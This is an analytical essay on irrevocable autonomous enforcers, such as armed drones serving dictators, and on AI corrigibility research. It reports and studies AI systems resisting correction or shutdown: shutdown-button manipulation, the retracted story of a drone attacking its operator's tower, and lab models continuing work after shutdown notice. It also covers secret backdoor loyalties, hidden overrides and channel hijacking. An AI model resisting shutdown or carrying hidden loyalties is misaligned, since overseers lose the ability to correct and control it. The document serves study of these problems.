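In 1960 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, described an extreme automatic threat in order to reject it. A computer, perhaps thousands of feet underground, would destroy all human life if its sensors detected, say, five nuclear explosions over the United States. The passage, reprinted in Air Force Magazine as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), also describes a version closer to policing. The United States would write a criminal code for the Soviet Union that listed every forbidden act,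 and a well-informed computer would blow up the world at the first violation.

Kahn agreed that an automatic machine would maximize the chance that deterrence worked. He objected that a failure "kills too many people and kills them too automatically", and a coding error could cause one. He also expected the Soviets to rush to build their own machine and publish their own code, and the first paragraph of each code would probably forbid the other side's machine.

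The Hudson Institute, a think tank that Kahn helped found, lists the six qualities he wanted in a deterrent: frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, non-accident prone and controllable. Autonomous enforcers could have the first four. They would be prone to accidents, and nobody could control them, because they are inexorable only as long as nobody can stop them.

Kahn's rejection of the doomsday machine only partly applies to a ruler with armed drones. A wrong attack in a city square might kill dozens of people, and some rulers would accept that. Kahn also thought the superpowers would never build such a machine because both had so much to lose. A ruler who expects to die if he loses office may see less reason for caution.

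### No amnesty and no retreat

Suppose the ruler announces his rule about the square and 20,000 people come anyway. Some want to test him, and others never heard the warning because he shut down the mobile networks that afternoon. Schelling noted that it is hard to deter people with a threat they cannot receive.

At this point the threat has failed, and both sides would be better off if the ruler dropped it. He could order soldiers to hold their fire and claim that he had meant only armed protesters, but he could not stop enforcers that accept no recall orders.

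The ruler also loses the ability to bargain. Rebels who would surrender in return for their lives will fight on if the machines will shoot them regardless. If a foreign government threatens sanctions unless the killing stops, he cannot comply. That could help him, since pressure is pointless against someone who clearly can't give in, but it also leaves the foreign government with fewer options short of destroying the machines.

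The ruler also cannot correct a mistake. If a clerk enters the wrong coordinates, the machines may fire on people at a tram stop until their batteries run out.

The ruler's own rules may even apply to him. If his car crosses the square at five past nine, the machines will attack it unless their orders exempt him. The machines could exempt him only by recognizing his face or a signal from his car, and anyone who copied the signal would be exempt too. If the machines also guard their own depot against intruders, they would treat the minister he sends to shut them down as an intruder.

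The arrangement has one advantage for subjects, which is that it makes a ruler's promise of safety easier to believe. Schelling showed that some threats work only when combined with a promise, in this case that people who obey will not be harmed. Dictators find this promise hard to make believable, because protesters who go home on the offer of an amnesty may fear arrest the following week. A ruler cannot send a machine that takes no new orders after them. He can still send his ordinary police, so the less control he has over the police, the more believable the promise is.

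### Promises to generals and ministers

Regime insiders are usually a greater danger to a dictator than protesters are. The political scientist Milan Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, traced how 303 authoritarian leaders lost power by nonconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205 of them (68%), popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratize. To keep insiders loyal, a ruler has to promise them a share of power and money, but Svolik points out that dictatorships have no independent authority that could make him keep his word.

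The economist Roger Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, modeled how such promises can be believable anyway. A ruler needs captains to fight off challengers. In one of Myerson's numerical examples, ruling yields an income of 90 a year, a challenger appears every five years on average, fighting costs each captain 5, and everyone discounts future income at 5% a year. If each battle is an even match, a captain will fight only for a yearly income of at least:

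5 × (0.05 + 0.2) ÷ 0.5 = 2.5

Between battles, the ruler is tempted to stop paying his captains. Suppose they meet at his court, so that if he cheats one, all of them hear of it and desert him. If he cheats, he keeps the whole 90 a year until the next challenger defeats him, which has a present value of 360. If he pays 14 captains, he keeps only 55 a year but has an even chance of surviving each challenge, which by Myerson's formula is worth about 367. Paying 15 captains is worth only 350, less than cheating them, so he can credibly promise to pay 14 captains but not 15.

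If there is no court and no captain knows how the ruler treats the others, the ruler can credibly recruit fewer captains. Myerson concludes that a leader gains by creating a body that could bring him down. The Niskanen Center's *The Paradox of Power* describes a similar case in the English Crown. Once lenders were certain the government would repay them, it could borrow far more and at much lower cost, including for its wars with France.

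Machines that obey the ruler's every order would undermine this arrangement. If they win his battles whether or not he pays the captains, he loses nothing by cheating and saves 35 a year. Captains who foresaw this would not help him get the machines. Myerson treats tyrants who abused their own courtiers, such as Stalin, as exceptions whose early supporters misjudged them. A ruler with obedient machines would not need the supporters who misjudged him for any later battle.

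Enforcers that ignore new orders could instead bind the ruler. If their standing orders were to guard each captain's house and income against anyone, including the ruler's police, they would be the independent authority that Svolik finds missing in dictatorships. Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) argue that a deal shares power only if breaking it would hurt the ruler, and they count third-party enforcers among the ways to ensure that. But Boix and Svolik (2009) explain that dictators lack such an authority because it would itself check their power. A ruler strong enough to install these machines would have little reason to want them, unless he could not win the captains' support without them.

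### What would make the commitment believable

A commitment works only if others know about it, and secrecy kept others from knowing about the Soviet Perimeter system. A ruler who announced that his machines would carry on without him would be telling plotters that killing him would not end the danger to them. That might be his best reason to have such a force.

The ruler would struggle to prove that he could not call the machines off. A demonstration can show that a machine fired, but not that nobody could have stopped it. He could let the opposition's engineers confirm that the machines have no receiver, but they would also learn how to fool the sensors, and they could inspect only the machines he showed them.

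The ruler must also be unable to undo the commitment in secret, which is difficult to ensure with today's hardware. A drone with a 20-minute battery has to land at least every 20 minutes, and each time he could load new orders or keep it on the ground. His commitment would therefore last for one flight. To extend it, he would need automatic charging and repair, or technicians who kept launching the drones against his wishes. If he relied on technicians, they would be binding him, and someone could bribe or persuade them. Schelling saw the same weakness in the house buyer's bet, since the seller can pay the third person to release the buyer.

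The rules also have to fit events that nobody foresaw. Schelling advised leaving as little room for judgment as possible, because the person threatened will expect the threatener to use any visible loophole to avoid carrying out the threat. He accepted that this could make a threat arbitrary, for example by punishing people for carrying weapons instead of for using them. A drone can easily detect whether someone is in the square after nine, but that person might be a nurse going home from a late shift or someone who ran outside with their family during an earthquake. If the ruler adds an exception for emergencies, protesters can stage an emergency. Software that judged each case on its merits might spare the nurse, but people could no longer predict what it would punish, and the threat would be less certain.

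Schelling also suggested a less drastic way to gain credibility: breaking a large threat into small ones. Police can warn a crowd, then fine people, then use tear gas, and each step makes the next one more believable. A ruler who does this can still stop, which weakens the case for enforcers he cannot recall.

### The hidden override

The obvious compromise is to announce that nobody can stop the machines while secretly keeping a way to do so. Suppose subjects think there is a probability h that a secret override exists and a probability u that the ruler would use it when a crowd gathered. Then:

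chance that the threat goes ahead = 1 − h × u

Suppose people think there is a 50% chance that the ruler has a secret override, and an 80% chance that he would use it if he had one. They would then put the chance that the machines carry out his threat at 60%, even if there is no override. The ruler can't fix this by denying that he has one, because he would deny it either way. If he does have one and uses it to show mercy, everyone learns that the machines can be stopped.

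Plotters also have reason to steal an override. They normally have to win over officers one at a time, and any officer may report the plot. With the right key, they could take control of an entire armed force without persuading a single soldier. The table compares the main options, assuming that enemies have not tampered with the machines.

| Design | What subjects can expect | What a thief of the key gains | What the ruler can still do |
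|---|---|---|---|
| No override | Punishment every time the software detects a violation | There is no key | Nothing until the machines run down |
| Secret signal that only stops them | The same, until someone suspects the signal | A way to leave the ruler undefended | Stop them once without having prepared anyone for it |
| Known signal that only stops them | That he may give in under pressure | The same, and everyone knows to look for it | Grant amnesties and strike bargains |
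| Secret key that gives new orders | The same as with no override, until someone suspects the key | The whole force | Anything, including breaking his promises |
| No override, but a public expiry date | Punishment until that date | There is no key | Bargain over whether to renew the orders |

An expiry date is the best of these designs for a ruler who insists on commitment, because it limits how long a mistake can last without creating an override key, though he would still be subject to his machines until that date. A signal that can only stop the machines is much safer for everyone else, but a ruler who keeps one gives up most of the credibility he wanted.

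Requiring several people to act together, as nuclear forces do, would make theft harder but let any one of them block the ruler from showing mercy. If he could get them all to agree within an hour, subjects would expect him to do so, and the threat would be weak again.

### Enforcers that refuse unlawful orders

In a more hopeful version, the machines accept recall and most orders but refuse to break the law. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose this in *Law-Following AI* for AI agents, software that can do computer-based tasks as well as human experts. As *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) summarizes the proposal, such agents should reject illegal actions even when these serve the people they work for. The proposal is modeled on the law of agency, which covers people who act on behalf of others. The law holds employees responsible for crimes they commit on a boss's orders,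 so that bosses cannot profit by having others do harm.

The opposite of a law-following agent is an "AI henchman", O'Keefe's term in an interview with Lawfare for an agent that is perfectly loyal and willing to break the law. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan argue in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (2025) that before giving agents government power, governments should verify that they obey the law even when told to break it.

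Armed machines required to follow the law would have to refuse unlawful orders by design, as soldiers sometimes do by choice. In December 1989 the Romanian army stopped using force against protesters, and within three days the dictator Nicolae Ceauşescu was under arrest. Machines that obeyed every order would have kept shooting, whereas law-following machines would have refused the first unlawful order without anyone having to risk a court-martial. Law-following machines would also help an honest ruler, since generals and lenders could believe his promises if his machines would not help him seize their property.

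The strongest objection to law-following enforcers is that a dictator can change the law. If the assembly he controls legalizes shooting at gatherings, the machines will shoot. Designers could bind them to a constitution that is slow to amend, but someone has to interpret it. If a court does, the ruler can appoint its judges. If the software does, it may overrule officials who are right, and how far a machine should defer to its controller is a separate problem. Law-following machines would still force the ruler to change the law in public before the killing starts, which gives people some warning.

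Existing law may also fit machines badly. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that some acts are harmless when people do them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI. One policeman watching a street is ordinary, but 10,000 drones following every resident could end private life without any single drone breaking a rule. Many laws depend on intent, which is hard to apply to a machine. An enforcer would also have trouble judging the intent of the people it polices. For example, whether force against a man holding a bottle is lawful can depend on whether he is about to throw it.

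O'Keefe and colleagues call their proposal only a first step, and they wrote it for software agents, not weapons. In a dictatorship, the ruler owns the machines and can have engineers retrain them, so the rule binds him only if somebody he does not control can check the software and prevent changes to it.

### AI-enabled coups

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could replace the many people whose cooperation has so far been needed to seize power. A head of state could order AI systems loyal only to him to do what officers would refuse to do. A developer could build a secret loyalty into systems sold to an army, so that they would obey the developer when it mattered. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself.

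A secret loyalty is an override that the ruler doesn't know about. He might believe that nobody can override his enforcers after launch, while an engineer at the manufacturer has trained them to ignore anyone who wears a certain pattern. Inspectors would have to find the situation that triggers this behavior among the countless ones the software could encounter.

One reader objected that a person who seizes power with fully autonomous enforcers would have to trust the AI, and could not easily use humans to control it. He would make it easy for systems with goals of their own to take power. This is a good reason for a careful plotter not to try, but it would do little to protect anyone else if he tried anyway. The objection applies mainly to general-purpose systems that can plan. A drone with a target list and a timer would not seek power, so the danger there is still the person who wrote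 the list.

### How long could such a regime last?

Researchers use the term lock-in for a situation that becomes very hard to change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that sufficiently advanced AI could preserve an institution's goals for millions of years or longer. Digital instructions can be copied exactly, copies can be checked against one another for errors, and software does not age and get replaced by successors with different views.

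Svolik's data give a rough idea of how autonomous enforcers could affect a dictator's time in power. If a dictator faced a 6% chance of removal each year, divided among causes in the same proportions as in those data, he would last about 17 years on average.

| Threats that the enforcers remove | Yearly chance of removal | Average time until removal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 17 years |
| Popular uprisings and public pressure | 4.8% | 21 years |
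| Regime insiders | 1.9% | 52 years |
| Both | 0.7% | 140 years |

Machines that only put down protests would add about four years. They would matter far more if they also protected the ruler from insiders, but that is harder because insiders include the people who load the machines' orders. The figure in the last row, which counts only assassination and foreign intervention, is far longer than a human life, so the regime could outlast its founder. The figures are optimistic for the ruler because blocking one route to power may push his opponents toward another.

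The best objection to lock-in is that fixed orders become outdated. Enforcers need spare parts, electricity and ammunition, and if they follow rules written for one decade, they may starve or shoot the workers who supply them in the next. A foreign army can also study an opponent that never changes its behavior. Svolik notes that dictators whose allies could no longer threaten them lost power in other ways: an occupying army removed Saddam Hussein, an uprising overthrew Muammar Qaddafi, and Stalin died of a stroke.

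Much more capable software could partly overcome this objection by repairing itself and adapting its tactics, but adapting would make it harder for the ruler to predict. Simpler enforcers would stay predictable but wear out sooner. In either case, if the machines still accepted no recall after the ruler died, his son would inherit a palace guarded by enforcers that followed his father's orders, and he would have to obey those orders too.

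## Accepting correction versus resisting capture

If the dead ruler's enforcers had accepted a recall order, his son could have stood them down, but so could anyone who had stolen the key used to authorize it. Any machine that accepts correction has this weakness, because it can check the messages it receives but not whether the sender is entitled to send them.

AI safety researchers have mostly studied how to build a machine that accepts correction. They usually assume that the person correcting it has the authority to do so.

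### Why a machine might resist correction

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues call a system corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it, despite having reasons to resist. Such a system lets people alter it or turn it off, does not deceive them, and repairs its shutdown button or reports the damage if the button breaks. Any machines it builds must accept correction too.

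Software doesn't need a survival instinct to resist shutdown. Soares and colleagues consider software that always picks the action with the highest expected score under a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes. Under almost any such formula, a machine that is off scores less than one that keeps working, so the software has an incentive to avoid shutdown.

One fix is to award the machine points for shutting down when someone presses the button, but an award of the wrong size gives it a reason to influence whether people press it. Suppose a finished mission scores 10. If obeying the button scores 3, the machine gains by keeping people from pressing it. If obeying scores 15, the machine gains by alarming people until they press it. An award of exactly 10 removes both incentives, but only until the score the machine expects from the mission changes.

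Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's coauthors, devised a correction that always keeps the two scores equal. A machine with this correction is indifferent to shutdown, so it will not make even a tiny effort to preserve the ability to shut down. If it writes the software for a fleet of bulldozers, and it takes an extra minute to make them obey the button, it will skip that step.

The correction also credits a shutdown with the average score of the cases in which nobody presses the button, and the machine can exploit this. Suppose the machine scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected score is 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads. Those cases average 10, so the shutdowns are also credited with 10, and the machine's expected score rises to 10.

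Soares and colleagues set five criteria for a machine with a shutdown button. The machine should shut down when someone presses the button, have no incentive to prevent the press, have no incentive to cause it, build only machines that also obey the button, and otherwise pursue its normal goal. The researchers knew of no design that met all five.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues tried a different approach, making the machine unsure what its user wants. The machine tries to maximize value for the human but can only estimate how good a proposed action would be. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to let it proceed or switch it off. Switching off has a value of zero.

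A rational human allows only actions that are good for her, so a machine that waits for her approval keeps all the gains and avoids all the losses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with such a human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the machine is unsure whether the action would be good or bad. A machine that is certain of the action's value learns nothing by asking, and if it also expects the human to make mistakes, it does better to bypass her.

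The result depends on a shutdown being evidence that the action was bad. If lightning turns machines off at random, a shutdown is no evidence at all, and a shutdown by a confused human can be almost as uninformative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. According to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), a very uncertain machine has a strong incentive to wait but becomes too inefficient to be useful.

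*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) argues that a machine might still not defer, either because it does not value learning or because it is not certain to learn what people actually want. The second reason matters more for weapons, because a machine that receives orders over a radio link may be learning what an enemy wants.

### When an opponent may hold the switch

In the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the human may be confused but is on the machine's side. The extension below is this report's own, uses invented numbers, and adds an opponent who sometimes controls the channel.

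Suppose a drone's software proposes an attack that is worth +10 with a chance of 0.8 and −30 with a chance of 0.2, because the truck may turn out to be an ambulance. If the drone acts alone, the expected value is:

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2

If it defers to a rightful controller who blocks every wrong attack, the expected value is:

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Now suppose an opponent holds the channel with chance h and reverses every decision. He blocks the right attacks and allows the wrong ones, which is worth 0.2 × (−30) = −6. The value of deferring becomes:

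8 × (1 − h) − 6 × h = 8 − 14h

This is above 2 only when h is below 6/14, or about 43%. If the opponent can block attacks but not order them, the value is 8 − 8h, and deferring is better until h reaches 75%.

In the last column of the table, the opponent can only jam the channel, and the drone acts alone when it gets no answer.

| Chance that the opponent interferes | He reverses every decision | He can only block | He can only jam, and the drone then acts alone |
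|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 10% | 6.6 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| 25% | 4.5 | 6 | 6.5 |
| 50% | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 75% | −2.5 | 2 | 3.5 |

Hijacking does more harm than jamming. Each time the opponent takes over the channel, the expected value falls by 14, from 8 to −6. If he jams it, the value falls by 8 if the drone breaks off and by 6 if it carries on. Carrying on is better here only because the odds favor the attack, and the abort-or-continue formula for lost contact would give the same result.

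The 43% limit depends on the stakes. Let G be the expected gain from right attacks (8 in the example) and L the expected loss from wrong ones (6). Against an opponent who reverses decisions, deferring is the best choice while:

h < smaller of G and L ÷ (G + L)

The limit can never exceed 50%. If the loss from a wrong attack were 100 instead of 30, L would be 20 and the drone should never attack unsupervised. Its alternative to deferring would be to stay off, and the limit would fall to 8/28, about 29%. But if the opponent could only block the channel, deferring would never be worse than staying off, however often he held it.

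Mistakes by the rightful controller also lower the limit. If he accidentally reverses one decision in ten, the limit in the original example falls from 43% to about 37%. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) uses similar arithmetic for a human who picks the best option when rational and the worst when not. It also models a machine defending against an adversary, with a human who can help the machine. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that the human has no incentive to lie to the machine. An opponent who has taken over the channel does have that incentive.

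A hijacker who rarely controls the channel can still send a large share of the stop orders. Suppose he holds the channel for 100 of 1,000 proposed attacks. The rightful controller stops 180 of the other 900, and the hijacker stops 80 of his 100, so 31% of all stop orders are hostile. The drones should still obey all the stop orders, because ignoring them would allow 180 wrong attacks and only 80 right ones. At the 43% limit, obeying and ignoring stop orders are equally good.

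If a thousand drones share a flaw, a 10% chance of hijacking may mean a 10% chance of losing all of them at once, a risk the averages don't show. A commander who could not survive that loss should accept a lower limit than the formula gives.

### The drone that attacked its own tower

In 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference about a drone that resisted correction. It earned points for destroying air-defense missiles, but its operator sometimes forbade an attack. According to The Irish Times' *AI controlled US military drone reportedly kills operator in test* (2023), Hamilton said the drone killed the operator in a simulation because he was keeping it from its objective. After its trainers penalized it for killing him, Hamilton said, it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

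Nobody had run the test. A report of the talk had gone viral, as *US Air Force denies AI drone attacked operator in test* recounts, and on June 2 the society added a correction to its website. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* reports that Hamilton admitted he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a thought experiment from outside the military. An Air Force spokesperson also denied that the service had run any such simulation. Verdict's *Claim that drone chose to kill its operator denied* reports that Hamilton still considered the outcome plausible.

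The story is therefore not evidence about how real drones behave, but its logic can be checked. Eight years earlier, Soares and colleagues had warned against adding penalties to a machine that already has an incentive to resist, because it will find a way to raise its score that the penalties don't cover. In Hamilton's story, the penalties didn't cover the tower.

For a drone to gain by silencing its operator, its scoring also has to reward the attack itself instead of what the operator wants. In the off-switch game, the machine is rewarded for doing what the person wants, so a veto is evidence that the attack would be bad and the machine gains nothing by silencing the person who sends it.

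The story also depends on what the drone is allowed to do after losing contact. If losing contact ended the mission, the drone would forfeit its points by destroying the tower. A fail-deadly default, which lets the drone continue its attack without contact, may help against jamming, but it would give a score-maximizing machine a reason to cut its own link.

### Can anyone prove that a machine will accept correction?

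The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved three theorems in *The shutdown problem* (2024) suggesting that machines meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause their own shutdown, even when they lose something by doing so. One condition is that the machine compares only results, giving no weight to whether it tampered with its shutdown button.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that these conditions hold in the cases that matter most. If people urgently ask a machine to shut down, their request is evidence that continuing would be dangerous. A machine that gives weight to human wishes also would not treat tampering after such a request as neutral. The argument is persuasive when the request is genuine, but a hijacker sends a stop order because the attack would hurt him, so his order is evidence that the attack should go ahead.

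*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) contains the most ambitious positive result. Nayebi proved that no single reward score can satisfy all five criteria in every environment of a certain class, in which the machine can tamper with its rewards and some catastrophes earn it points. His design therefore uses five separate scores, for waiting for approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and, last, doing the task. The scores are weighted far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for a loss on any safety score.

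Nayebi proved that a machine with these scores always waits for the human in a one-step version of the game. Over many steps, with imperfectly learned scores, the chance of a violation stays below a bound that grows with the errors in the scores. Engineers still have to find a way to measure truthfulness or irreversibility accurately, which Nayebi acknowledges is hard for software that works for hours.

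He also showed that accepting correction and doing good are logically independent. His guarantee of a benefit assumes a vigilant human who switches the machine off whenever continuing would be worse, and a hijacker does the opposite. The machine's score for waiting is the same whoever answers, so a provably corrigible machine would be just as obedient to a hijacker.

Nayebi considers an attacker who rewrites the machine itself. No program can determine, for every possible machine and environment, whether the machine will ever misbehave, because such a program could also solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936. However, an inspector can efficiently check whether a machine misbehaves within a limited number of steps. A drone with a 20-minute battery runs for a limited number of steps, but the inspector would also need an accurate model of its surroundings, and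 an enemy can change those surroundings.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to change a goal that leads a machine to resist updates into one that leads it to accept them. With each action, the machine can accept or reject updates. The designer scores both options by what the action would be worth if the machine rejected updates, then adds a small bonus for accepting, so the machine never gains by rejecting them. But unless something else checks where an update comes from, the machine also gets the bonus for accepting a hijacker's update.

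These designs can also reduce performance. Thorstad discusses a method that trains machines to be neutral about how long they operate. In one of his examples, a machine can press a button to extend a game from two steps to five and collect more coins. A neutral machine presses it only half the time, no matter how many coins the extra steps would bring.

In September 2026, *The Veto Variable* still described building a machine that is stably indifferent to correction as an unsolved problem. This does not contradict Nayebi, whose machine ranks correction above everything else instead of being indifferent to it. His proof shows that this ranking works if the scores are right, but nobody has yet shown that they are right in a machine operating for long periods among people who are trying to fool it.

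### How well the theory fits today's drones

The drones in Ukraine have no aims to defend. Their tracking software does not represent the pilot, the link or the possibility of recall, so it cannot have an incentive to prevent recall. Soares and colleagues write that it is straightforward to make simple machines shut down at the press of a button, and that the problem begins only when a machine can consider disabling the button or manipulating people. When a pilot fails to recall a drone today, it is usually because the order did not arrive.

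More capable software may be different. In laboratory tests that Thorstad reviews, some leading AI models kept working despite notice of a shutdown, though clearer instructions mostly stopped this behavior. If armies use such models to assign targets to many drones, the theory will apply to that software before it applies to the drones.

The off-switch game is still useful for today's drones if we treat the designer, instead of the machine, as the player. A designer who leaves out the receiver chooses, for every drone of that model, to act without asking. In the example, this is worth doing to prevent hijacking only if the enemy controls the link more than 43% of the time, and few commanders would launch a drone if they thought the risk was that high. Jamming is far more common than hijacking, and a receiver does almost no harm under jamming because the drone can still act alone when it gets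 no answer. Fear of hijacking is therefore a weak reason to give up recall when the drone can authenticate its orders. A ruler who wants his threats to be irrevocable has a different reason to give up recall, which this calculation doesn't include.

### Making attacks harder to order than to stop

With authentication, most attempted hijackings leave a drone without orders instead of under the opponent's control. If an opponent interferes 25% of the time, authentication raises the value of deferring from 4.5 to 6 when drones without orders break off, and to 6.5 when they carry on.

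An army can guard against a stolen key or a bribed key holder by dividing the power to approve an attack among several people, as nuclear forces do. Suppose each key holder has a 10% chance of being under the opponent's control, independently of the others.

| Approval needed for an attack | Chance that the opponent can order wrong attacks | Chance that he can block right ones | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
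| One holder | 10% | 10% | 6.6 |
| Both of two holders | 1% | 19% | 6.4 |
| Any two of three holders | 2.8% | 2.8% | 7.6 |

Requiring both key holders to agree has the same trade-off as dividing police drones between two rival services, and here it lowers the average value slightly. Under these rules, the second key is worth having only if L is greater than G, that is, if the weapon would do more harm than good if unsupervised. Nuclear weapons clearly meet this condition, but a drone over a supply road used only by the military may not. Requiring two of three holders to agree is better on both counts, because one bad or missing holder can neither order an attack nor prevent one.

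The calculation assumes that the holders fail independently and that all three can be reached. If they share one radio link, one jammer cuts off all three. They also need time to answer, so they cannot vote during the last 18 seconds of a dive. Using several key holders suits slower decisions, such as approving a search area, a target list or a software update.

A designer can also limit what the channel can do. If a drone's receiver accepts only an order to stop, a thief cannot give it a new target. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown command as an emergency stop whose value does not depend on the task. A drone built this way would stop on the same signal whether it was hunting a tank or a truck, without weighing the order against the mission's importance.

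A stop-only channel does not by itself guarantee the 75% limit. If the drone attacks unless someone stops it, an opponent can send false stop orders to end the right attacks and jam genuine ones to let the wrong attacks proceed. Together, the two methods reverse every decision, and the limit falls back to 43%. To prevent this, the drone would have to treat silence as a stop and require regular permission that the opponent cannot forge, so that he could only block attacks.

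The result is an asymmetric design in which ordering an attack requires strong authentication and perhaps several people, while one person or the absence of a signal can stop it. This reduces the harm from hijacking but makes the weapon easier to stop by jamming. The US Strategic Air Command accepted that drawback for bombers on nuclear alert, but an army may not accept it for a cheap drone attacking through heavy jamming, because the jamming would stop nearly every flight.
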